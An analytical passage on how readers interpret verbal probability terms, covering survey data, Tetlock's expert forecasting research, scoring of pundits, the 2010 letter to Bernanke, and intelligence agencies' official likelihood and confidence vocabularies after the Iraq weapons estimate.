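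*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, with a median of 70 participants per study. The studies covered 35 expressions, whose averages rose fairly evenly from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite". For 29 of the 35, the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The other six expressions had only four studies each, so the test could easily have missed real differences. These results are consistent with Mosteller and Youtz, because statistically significant differences can still be modest.

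Vogel and colleagues describe their list as a common consensus across studies. That fairly describes the order of the words, but the list is a poor guide to how any one reader will interpret them. In one of the pooled studies, 115 American psychology students took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 95 percent. A government can rely on the averages to some extent to predict how the public will take a warning, but an analyst can't rely on them when writing for one president.

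### Which words people agree on

Two recent surveys are large enough to show which words readers interpret most differently. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 members of the public about 23 words and phrases and reported the results in a Harvard Business Review article, which The Youth Times reprinted as *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018). (The article credits the NATO experiment to Kent, though NATO's analysts ran it.) *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) gives the ranges that held 90 percent of the answers, which were 55 to 90 percent for "likely", 20 to 80 for "real possibility", and 90 to 100 even for "always".

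Kucharski (2026), in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz that showed people 19 phrases in random order and asked them to give a percentage for each. The table below uses figures that Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the answers of 5,174 participants.

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
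| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

People chose to take the quiz, and about two-thirds of them gave their country as Britain or the United States, so the general population may well disagree more. But they differed least about certainty and even chances, somewhat more about "likely" and "unlikely", and most about the "possible" family, which fits the older studies. Kent had wanted to reserve "possible" for cases where the writer gives no odds, but the survey answers suggest that readers supply odds anyway. British intelligence defines "realistic possibility" as a 40 to 50 percent chance, and the median answer was above that range.

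The phrase the Joint Chiefs sent to Kennedy, "a fair chance", is not among Kucharski's 19 phrases or the 35 that Vogel and colleagues pooled, so neither set directly shows whether Kennedy's favourable reading was unusual.

The quiz also tests Mosteller and Youtz's finding that a modifier such as "very" roughly halves the distance between a word's probability and the nearest end of the scale. In Kucharski's data "likely" averaged 72.6 percent, so "highly likely" should average 86.3, and it averaged 85.3. "Unlikely" averaged 19 percent, so "highly unlikely" should average 9.5, and it averaged 9.2. As a group, people evidently use these modifiers consistently, even though they disagree about what probability the unmodified word conveys.

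Differences between types of reader seem too small to explain much of the scatter. The Mauboussins found that women gave higher probabilities than men for ambiguous words such as "maybe" and "possibly". They found no meaningful differences by age, or between native and non-native speakers of English, except that native speakers put "slam dunk" at 93 percent and others at 81. Kucharski found that Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as Britons'. Differences may be larger between less similar countries. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian samples ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

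### The same reader in a different sentence

A person can use probability words consistently when nothing is at stake. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes an experiment in which 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they normally used, then used them to describe 101 spinners, each with a different proportion of red. Together the analysts used 170 different phrases, and only about 70 of the 119 had "likely" or "unlikely" on their lists. But each analyst was much more consistent with herself than with her colleagues.

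Readers interpret real forecasts partly through what they already believe about the event, including its base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen anyway. Somebody who reads that there is "a good chance" of snow will probably have a higher number in mind if the forecast is for Oslo than for Rome. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, cite research finding that even weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular numbers to particular phrases, vary in how they translate those phrases when the context changes.

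People also tend to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity bias. Bonnefon (2006) offers politeness as an explanation. People say "you might be misinformed" to soften a criticism, whatever they think the odds are. A patient told that she will "possibly" lose her hearing may similarly suspect that the doctor is being tactful, and raise her estimate of the odds.

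Two phrases can also lead people to different decisions even when people assign them the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people read that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would work, and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading "some possibility". That phrase draws attention to reasons the treatment might succeed, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to reasons it might fail. An official vocabulary that fixed the numbers for both phrases would not remove this difference.

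The average effect of context is less clear. Wark's sentences from real intelligence documents moved the most common answers by no more than ten points, and Mosteller and Youtz also reported mild effects. But Wintle and colleagues found that "likely" averaged 73 percent in sentences about foreign affairs, compared with only 54 percent in an earlier study of sentences about the climate. The two studies used different participants and official vocabularies, so the subject matter may account for only part of the gap.

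### Does it help to print the vocabulary?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a table defining its probability terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether people understood sentences from the panel's reports as the panel intended. In an international survey, participants could open the table through a link while reading, but they did so only about one time in eight.

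Even readers who can consult the table mostly give estimates outside its ranges. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that best estimates fell inside the right range 27 percent of the time for British readers and 25 percent for Australian readers. The table's design may be partly responsible, because "likely" covers everything above 66 percent and so includes the whole range of "very likely", which is not how most people would use the words. Readers' views on climate change also influenced their answers.

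Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the vocabulary of the US intelligence agencies, whose ranges do not overlap in this way. They gave 924 people, over half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the full table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the report's writers had meant.

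The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent, and the official range is 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53 percent. The table below gives the average results, along with those from a climate study by Budescu and colleagues that Wintle and colleagues used for comparison.

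| Format | Climate study: best estimate in range | Wintle and colleagues: best estimate in range | Wintle and colleagues: overlap of ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 21% | 59% | 32% |
| Separate table | 19% | 64% | 39% |
| Range on hovering | not tested | 65% | 40% |
| Range in the sentence | 30% | 82% | 66% |

A separate key helped little in one study and not at all in the other. Wintle and colleagues found that fewer than half of the people who could open the table or hover over the word did so, although the instructions mentioned these options. Among those who did, the overlap rose only to 44 percent with the table and 49 percent with the hovering text. These people chose to look, so they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

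Putting the range in the sentence worked much better, with 82 percent of best estimates falling inside the range printed beside the word. That is not especially high, because this is partly a test of whether people will repeat a range they have just read. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" caused more disagreement than "likely" and "very likely", as other researchers had found for negative wording.

Ho and colleagues tried fitting the numerical ranges of the climate panel's four terms to what readers take them to mean. Using Americans' interpretations, they set the boundary between neighbouring terms at the point where people were equally inclined to use either. They then tested these ranges against the answers of the British and Australian readers. Between 41 and 50 percent of best estimates fell within the new ranges, depending on the country and the method, compared with about a quarter for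 the panel's official ranges.

This improvement comes with a loss of precision. "Very likely" covers 75 to 100 percent in one of the new vocabularies and 65 to 100 percent in the other, because both are based on common usage, which is imprecise. Readers' interpretations fall within such wide ranges more easily, but a scientist who is 97 percent sure can no longer use the term to set her finding apart from one that is 76 percent likely.

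Intelligence analysts do not always share their employers' definitions. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian and 27 British analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent, could substitute for terms on the American and British official lists. The analysts put the terms in the same order as the lists but attached different numbers to them. The lists also differed from each other at the time, so an event with a 40 percent chance was "unlikely" on the American list and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

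### One phrase, two scores

Suppose an analyst writes that there is "a realistic possibility" of a coup by December. In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80 percent of answers for that phrase ran from 25 to 80 percent. The Brier scores for forecasts of 25 and 80 percent are as follows.

| Meaning assigned to the phrase | Score if the coup happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 | (0.25 − 0)² = 0.06 |
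| 80% | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 |

Somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If the coup happens, the analyst's forecast scores much better or much worse than that, depending on which reader scores it. An analyst who could choose the meaning afterwards would score 0.04 or 0.06 whatever happened. To do as well honestly, she would have to put at least 75 percent on the correct outcome every time.

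"Likely" is less ambiguous. Readers in the quiz took it to mean anything from 60 to 85 percent. Forecasts at those two ends score 0.16 and 0.02 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.72 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so both readings of "likely" do better than she does if the event happens and worse if it does not. The outcome therefore shows whether "likely" was better or worse than saying 50 percent, but not exactly how much. Printing an official range beside the word reduces this uncertainty without removing it. "Likely (55–80%)" can still score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.64 if the event does not happen.

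These experiments tested readers, so they can't establish why writers choose their words. The analyst in the example gains the same room to manoeuvre whether or not she wanted it. She may not even be aware of it, since people tend to assume that others understand such phrases as they do. Psychologists asked doctors for ranges that would cover 90 percent of other doctors' interpretations, and the ranges covered less than 65 percent on average.

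## Pundits and experts put to the test, 1984 to 2011

In 1984, when Philip Tetlock had just received tenure at Berkeley, American experts were arguing bitterly about where the Soviet Union was heading. In an interview, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals feared President Reagan would drive the Soviets back towards Stalinism or even into nuclear war. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but that it would never change. Neither side foresaw that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the next year, would introduce radical reforms that ended with the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991.

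Almost everyone still felt they had been right. Conservatives said Reagan had forced the Soviets to change, and liberals said the Soviet economy was crumbling and change would have come anyway. Both explanations depend on what would have happened under a different American president, which nobody can check. Tetlock noticed how easily people explained what almost none of them had predicted, and decided to collect experts' forecasts before the events, beginning with specialists on the Soviet Union.

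### Scoring the experts

Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost twenty years, 284 experts from universities, government and think tanks had given him 82,361 forecasts, mostly about events one, three or five years ahead. Collins explains in a summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, that experts typically rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, they might judge whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. A rating of 8 meant an 80 percent chance. This format kept the experts from being vague about the event, the date or the likelihood.

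Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of a "dart-throwing chimp", his name for random guessing, which in the long run gives each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance. He also compared them with simple rules, such as assuming that leaders would lose office as often as they had in the past.

An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than the chimp if she is overconfident. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the chimp scores 0.67 on every question with three outcomes. Suppose an expert always gives 80 percent to the outcome she thinks most likely and 10 percent to each of the other two. She scores 0.06 when her preferred outcome happens and 1.46 when it does not. If it happens half the time, she is picking the right outcome much more often than one time in three, but her average score is 0.76, which is worse than the chimp's. If she had said 50,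 25 and 25 percent, she would have averaged 0.63, which is better than the chimp's score.

Overconfidence of this kind was common among Tetlock's experts. He says that when they were 85 percent confident, they were right roughly 65 to 70 percent of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, about 15 percent of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of their sure things did not. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that the experts did about as well as "dilettantes", meaning professionals forecasting outside their own field, and better than undergraduates. They also exaggerated the chance of change. In 1988, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman guessed that the average expert would struggle to outperform an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, which Tetlock considers a more or less accurate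 summary of the data.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says the study showed that specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation when predicting changes in leadership, policy and the economy. It did not show that experts were no better than chimps, according to the paper, and the conclusion many readers drew, that experts know nothing about the future, is too strong. Tetlock himself had encouraged the harsher reading. Priceonomics quotes him calling the average expert "only a bit better" than the chimp, and in 2015 he told a class that it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better when forecasting five years ahead.

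The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), praised Tetlock's book but objected that its questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", because Tetlock had deliberately avoided questions he considered dumb. Leaving out every question that any competent specialist would get right does make the specialists' advantage over random guessing look smaller than it is. The objection applies less to the comparison between experts and simple rules, since the rules had to answer the same hard questions.

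### Fame and accuracy

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their politics or credentials did. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions. The foxes forecast better. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, he adds that the media prize the opposite qualities in pundits, particularly the tenacity to win ideological fights.

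Experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes a stronger claim from the critic Louis Menand's review, that accuracy had an inverse relationship to self-confidence and renown. This is a correlation, so fame may make people overconfident, or producers may prefer guests who already are. Tetlock seems to favour the second explanation, at least in part, since he told Big Think that the best forecasters rarely get on television because they are too likely to say "on the one hand; on the other hand".

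Tetlock measured overconfidence from the numbers that experts gave him and did not score what they said on air, so his finding is compatible with the complaint that pundits are vague. An expert could sound very sure of himself on television while saying nothing that a viewer could later check.

### Excuses that a vague forecaster does not need

Experts whose forecasts had failed often refused to admit they were wrong. They could say that the event had almost happened, that it would happen later, or that an outside shock nobody could have foreseen was to blame. Suppose that in 1988 an expert gave the Soviet Communist Party a 90 percent chance of still being in power in 1993. He could argue that the hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991 nearly saved the party, or that it would return to power once the reforms failed. He could also say that his analysis was sound, but that the rise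 of a man like Gorbachev was an accident.

Tetlock heard similar arguments in 2004, when American forces had not found the weapons of mass destruction that supporters of the Iraq war had predicted. Some supporters said the weapons would still turn up, or that Saddam Hussein's followers had taken them to Syria. Others admitted they had overestimated the arsenal but called this the right mistake, since underestimating it would have been more dangerous.

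Such excuses are sometimes true. Tetlock therefore asked many people many questions, so that bad luck would tend to cancel out. He and his colleagues later tested the "almost" defence directly. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked experts how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 2022 they could score the last of these forecasts. Specialists beat generalists on this topic, though not on changes to national borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, but would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Appealing to what nearly happened may therefore make an expert's record worse. The size of these effects is uncertain because, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, the samples were small and the probability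 scale was flawed.

The imaginary expert on the Soviet Union needed an excuse only because his forecast included a probability, 90 percent, and a date, 1993. If he had written that the Communist Party "may well" survive for some time, he wouldn't have needed one.

In 2015, Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen collected forecasts for Good Authority about the Iran nuclear deal that would be hard to prove wrong. Bret Stephens of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Iran would "probably get its bomb", but only "sooner or later", so he could never be wrong about the timing. David Brooks wrote in the *New York Times* that members of Congress who voted for the deal "may" be increasing the chance of a wider war "further down the road". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Brooks could count that as the war he meant or deny that he had predicted one. Nicholas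 Kristof warned in the same paper that Iran would be more likely to get the bomb if Congress killed the deal. Congress let it stand, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, so Kristof could argue either that his condition was met or that it wasn't.

### The letter to Ben Bernanke

The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke about the Federal Reserve's bond purchases was just as hard to score. The signatories did not specify a price index, a date, a probability or the rate of inflation that would have confirmed their warning. In the text reproduced in Economics21's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, they also did not explain whether "currency debasement" meant a fall against other currencies, against gold or in what a dollar would buy.

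Less obviously, the letter also gave no way to tell whether the purchases had caused any inflation that followed. Its warning implied a comparison with what would have happened without the purchases. Even if inflation had reached 10 percent in 2012, Bernanke's supporters could have blamed oil prices.

The signatories were more definite about jobs, writing that they did not think the purchases would "achieve the Fed's objective of promoting employment". Unemployment fell from 9.8 percent in November 2010 to 5.9 percent in September 2014. This seems to count against the letter, although unemployment might have fallen as fast without the Fed's help. The Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right* defended the letter by arguing that experience supported the view that a Fed-managed recovery would be "subpar". That is a weaker claim than the letter's, because even a subpar recovery can create millions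 of jobs.

The signatories' defences of the inflation warning did not fit together well. Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* discusses replies from Cliff Asness and Niall Ferguson, who argued that warning of a risk was reasonable even if inflation never came. Jim Grant, in his remark about Wall Street, said that inflation had come. If the letter had named a price index, only one of these defences would have been available.

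Still, the argument about risk is a good one. The Big Questions' *Letters and Numbers* (2014), a sympathetic blog post, called Asness's essay "terrific". Suppose the signatories had put the chance of high inflation within four years at 20 percent, and the Fed had put it at 5 percent. After four years without high inflation, a reader who had thought both equally credible in 2010 should have favoured the Fed only slightly, by about 54 to 46. If high inflation had come, that reader should have favoured the signatories by 80 to 20. People who warn of a rare disaster can therefore legitimately gain far more credibility if it happens than they lose if it doesn't. A central bank might also be wise to act on a 20 percent risk if the damage would be great enough.

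But the reader needs the probabilities in advance. If the signatories had put the chance of inflation at 80 percent, four years of low inflation should have led the reader to favour the Fed by about 83 to 17. Because they gave no figure, each of them can now choose the one that makes the failed forecast look least damaging. Their critics could also assume whatever figure suited them. More than seven years after the letter, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* complained that no signatory was known to have apologised. That complaint is fair only if the signatories had been confident that inflation would come.

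### Twenty-six pundits in an election year

Tetlock's experts answered questions he had written, whereas five students at Hamilton College in New York State tried to score what pundits had chosen to say in public. Their paper, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues), appeared in May 2011 and covered September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included Barack Obama's election as president.

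The students listed the 22 most widely read American columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday political programmes. Two names were on both lists, which left 56. The students drew people at random and ended up with 26 columnists, broadcasters, politicians and officials. They generally read 20 randomly chosen columns for each columnist and up to 20 transcripts for each television guest. Two students independently coded each person, then agreed on a final list of predictions.

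The students rated the wording of each prediction from 1 (the event would not happen) to 5 (it definitely would), with 3 for a hedge such as "maybe". A pundit gained a point for leaning the right way, lost one for leaning the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. The students then divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, with 15 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged, scored highest, at 8.2, and the columnist Cal Thomas scored lowest, at −8.7.

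Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study* said that anyone could match most of the pundits by flipping a coin. But in the students' own test, six people did significantly better than a coin, four did significantly worse, and there was too little evidence to tell for the other 16. More importantly, the test counted every hedge as a failure to be right. The table below uses the paper's counts to show how much this matters, and the last row adds up the results for all 26 people.

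| Pundit | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Share right, counting hedges | Share right, without hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 94% |
| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 38% | 56% |
| Sam Donaldson | 7 | 9 | 9 | 28% | 44% |
| Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | 32% | 33% |
| Cal Thomas | 1 | 14 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| All 26 | 229 | 130 | 77 | 53% | 64% |

When these people made predictions without hedging, they were right nearly two-thirds of the time. George Will, one of the four the students rated worse than a coin flip, was right more often than wrong, and he is on that list because of his 16 hedges. It is reasonable to penalise hedging, but declining to commit is a different fault from usually being wrong.

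The 64 percent is not strong evidence of skill either, because many of the predictions were easy. David Brooks got credit for saying that the government would introduce oversight of the economy after the financial crisis. Some pundits also made the same prediction in different forms. Graham, a Republican senator and a friend of John McCain, repeatedly predicted that McCain would win, so one election result made all those predictions wrong. The same result helped the scores of Democrats who backed their own party. The students found that liberals predicted better even when forecasts about the November vote were excluded, but they warned against generalising from one period.

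The scoring also gave pundits no reason to report their confidence honestly. A pundit who thought an event had a 55 percent chance could expect to gain by saying it would happen, and saying "probably" earned the same score as saying "definitely".

The most serious weakness is that the students excluded much of the pundits' vaguest language before they began counting. They dropped statements they could not test, such as Maureen Dowd's remark that "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary". They also dropped conditional predictions whose condition was never met, including one of Kathleen Parker's about what would follow if Sarah Palin became president. They replaced anyone with fewer than five testable predictions, which may have removed the vaguest people from the study. The paper gives no count of the discarded statements. The finding that only 77 of 436 predictions were hedged therefore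 doesn't measure how vague pundits are.

The students kept some vague statements in the study. They counted Dowd's prediction of "a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time" as clear enough, and they treated Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson's "We will work through this" as a prediction about the economy. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether either prediction came true.

### Records kept since then

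Checking pundits by hand is slow, and most later efforts have been small. In 2022, Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and, as he recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, found them generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. A few commentators grade themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partly right, for a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. The report includes the reasons for each verdict, so readers can disagree, but the people who write the predictions also grade them.

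Language models have made it much easier to search through years of recorded talk. A developer, dschnurr (2025), built a system that finds predictions on the *All-In* podcast, on which technology investors discuss business and politics. The system records the exact quotation and a cleaned-up summary of each prediction, then a model searches the web and gives a verdict with citations. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip overall, although Jason Calacanis's accuracy rose from 40 percent in 2020 to 68 percent in 2025. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since being right half the time would be extraordinary for long shots but poor for safe bets.

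*Podcast Predictions Retrospective* (2026) matches podcast predictions to contracts on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Of 33 predictions from a single run in May 2026, 15 had settled about two weeks later, ten right and five wrong. Someone flipping coins would do at least that well about 15 percent of the time. Market prices are a better comparison than coin flips because they reflect what other people thought the chances were. Across the predictions, prices had moved against the speakers by an average of 4.9 cents on a contract that pays a dollar. But two weeks is a short time, and 18 predictions were still open.

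A Kalshi contract has a date and resolution criteria, but the person on the podcast may have specified neither, so matching the two partly involves guessing what the speaker meant. A language model that extracts predictions has to make similar guesses, and it may make the speaker sound more definite than he was. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) tested a system that extracts claims from tweets, including tweets about the US elections and the football World Cup. When a researcher compared the extracted claims with the tweets, one recurring error was that the model added premises or consequences that the tweets had only implied. A system that makes this error could extract from the letter to Bernanke a prediction that inflation would rise, and mark the signatories wrong for something they had carefully avoided saying.

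## Official vocabularies after the Iraq weapons estimate, 2002 to 2026

In October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq, the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that sounded more certain than the secret estimate behind it. The secret version, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". In the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the sentence began "Iraq has continued". The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings that lost "we judge" or "we assess". The public paper also left out a table of confidence levels and several agencies' dissents. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active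 nuclear programme.

The official who wrote the public paper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had dropped the phrases for reasons of style. According to a news story reposted by Global Policy Forum, he had not known whether the intelligence agencies or the government as a whole would publish the paper, and "we" would have made no sense if the government did. The committee replied that a public paper of 1998 had conveyed doubt without the word "we", in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". He could therefore have dropped "we" and kept the doubt, but that doesn't prove he meant to hide it. At least one edit added doubt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the secret text listed the nerve and blister agents that Iraq was making again, while the public text said that Iraq's renewed production "probably" included those agents.

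### What "we judge" leaves out

Keeping "we judge" would have helped less than the critics implied. The phrase indicates that analysts inferred something rather than observed it, but not how likely the inference is to be right. Officials in Wark's 1964 survey could not agree on what "we believe" meant, and "we judge" is no clearer. Even in the secret estimate, the second sentence, that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", had no qualifier.

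Elsewhere the analysts did give odds. They wrote that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade", and that there was an even chance that smallpox was part of its biological weapons programme. A reader could put the chance of smallpox at about 50 percent, but had no way to tell whether "we judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents" meant 60 percent or 95 percent.

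The table of confidence levels did not make the estimate clearer. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but they did not define "high". A single entry under moderate confidence combined two claims, that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon and that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. Under low confidence the agencies listed questions, such as when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, but gave no answers to which the low confidence could apply.

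None of this protected the agencies from blame. A presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly everything they judged about Iraq's weapons before the war (quoted in Treverton, 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*). The claims were definite enough for inspectors to refute, and it mattered little that analysts had only "judged" them to be true.

### From a text box to seven bands

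The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It also required reviewers to check whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, responded with a text box titled "What We Mean When We Say". The council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear programme, includes a version of the box that arranges seven terms along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly", with no numbers. It treats "might" and "may" much as Kent had treated "possible", but uses "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely event that would matter a great deal if it happened.

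In June 2007 the director, Mike McConnell, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* reported the directive, which set common standards for analysis in all the agencies. On 2 January 2015 a later director, James Clapper, signed a new version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). This version attached percentages to an official American vocabulary, more than fifty years after Kent had tried to. The table below compares it with Kent's five grades and Britain's probability yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office maintains. The directive also gives a second set of terms with the same ranges, such as "probable" for "likely".

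| Directive 203 | Kent | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Remote chance, up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | no term | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% | Likely or probable, 55–75% |
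| Very likely, 80–95% | no term | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, about 95% or more |

Kent had no word for a 15 percent chance of a coup, but an analyst can now call it "very unlikely" in Washington or "highly unlikely" in London. The American bands touch, so they cover every probability between 1 and 99 percent, although 20 percent falls under two terms. The British bands have gaps between them. Most of the gaps are harmless if analysts think in steps of five points, but no British term covers a chance of exactly 50 percent.

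"Likely" and "unlikely" together cover half of the American scale. An analyst who puts an event at 56 percent and a colleague who puts it at 79 percent must both call it "likely." Researchers can measure how much accuracy this rounding loses by applying it to forecasts that people originally gave as numbers. Wintle and colleagues found that readers who see only the word also often take it to mean a probability outside its defined range.

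Under the directive, analysts also should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They should make the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome as clear as they can, so that others can later assess whether they were accurate. Each agency must regularly review its products against the standards. But the directive does not require anyone to record the probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. The same omission had weakened the Defense Intelligence Agency's trial of percentages in the 1970s.

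### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen, and confidence is a rating of how good the basis for that probability is. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) illustrates the difference with a coin. An analyst can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent, because a closer look at the coin would be unlikely to change the figure.

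The Iran estimate explained this distinction in a text box but mostly disregarded it in its key judgments. The National Intelligence Council began those judgments by stating "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 uses of "confidence" in the key judgments and argued that the word was used in place of a likelihood, not to qualify one. For example, the analysts wrote that they had "moderate confidence" that Tehran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, but readers could not tell from this whether they saw a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance that it had.

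The estimate gives both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same prediction in four of the 19 instances, although Friedman and Zeckhauser write that it never does. One is the statement, made "with low confidence", that Iran "probably has imported" some material usable in weapons. Combining the two can confuse readers, who may take "low confidence" to mean that "probably" is too strong. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* raises a different objection to the other 15 or so. It argues that analysts had no need to write "we assess" if they were sure that Iranian military bodies had been working on a weapon, and should have said how likely it was if they were not.

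The analysts had carefully explained their terms for uncertainty, but the most damaging misreading of the estimate was of the term "nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined it as weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium, the main target of American sanctions policy. Many people read the estimate's first sentence without the footnote and concluded that Iran had stopped being a nuclear problem. President Bush called the wording "eye-popping". According to Treverton, the finding itself held up, and senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012.

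Officials who received intelligence kept complaining about confidence levels. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 directive forbids analysts in every agency to combine the two in one sentence. For example, they may write that Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" (an invented case from the National Intelligence University), and then say in a new sentence that they have moderate confidence in this judgment and explain why.

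The university's example comes from a paper on confidence levels that it wrote in about 2019 and that ODNI released in 2024. The paper explains why the separate sentences did not end the confusion. Most agencies used the same three levels but had different criteria for them. All of them stressed the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. The paper also mentions "what appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products". It gives no count, so this is an impression, though one formed by people inside the system. If they are right, readers learned very little about any one judgment from its rating, because analysts gave most products the same one.

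Different criteria can produce opposite confidence ratings for the same judgment. Suppose an analyst with no secret reporting on Denmark writes that there will almost certainly be no coup there tomorrow. An agency that rates confidence by its sources would have to give this judgment low confidence, while one that considers how hard the question is could reasonably give it high confidence. Pairing "almost certainly" with "low confidence" makes sense under a definition based only on sources, although the university's paper calls it nonsensical.

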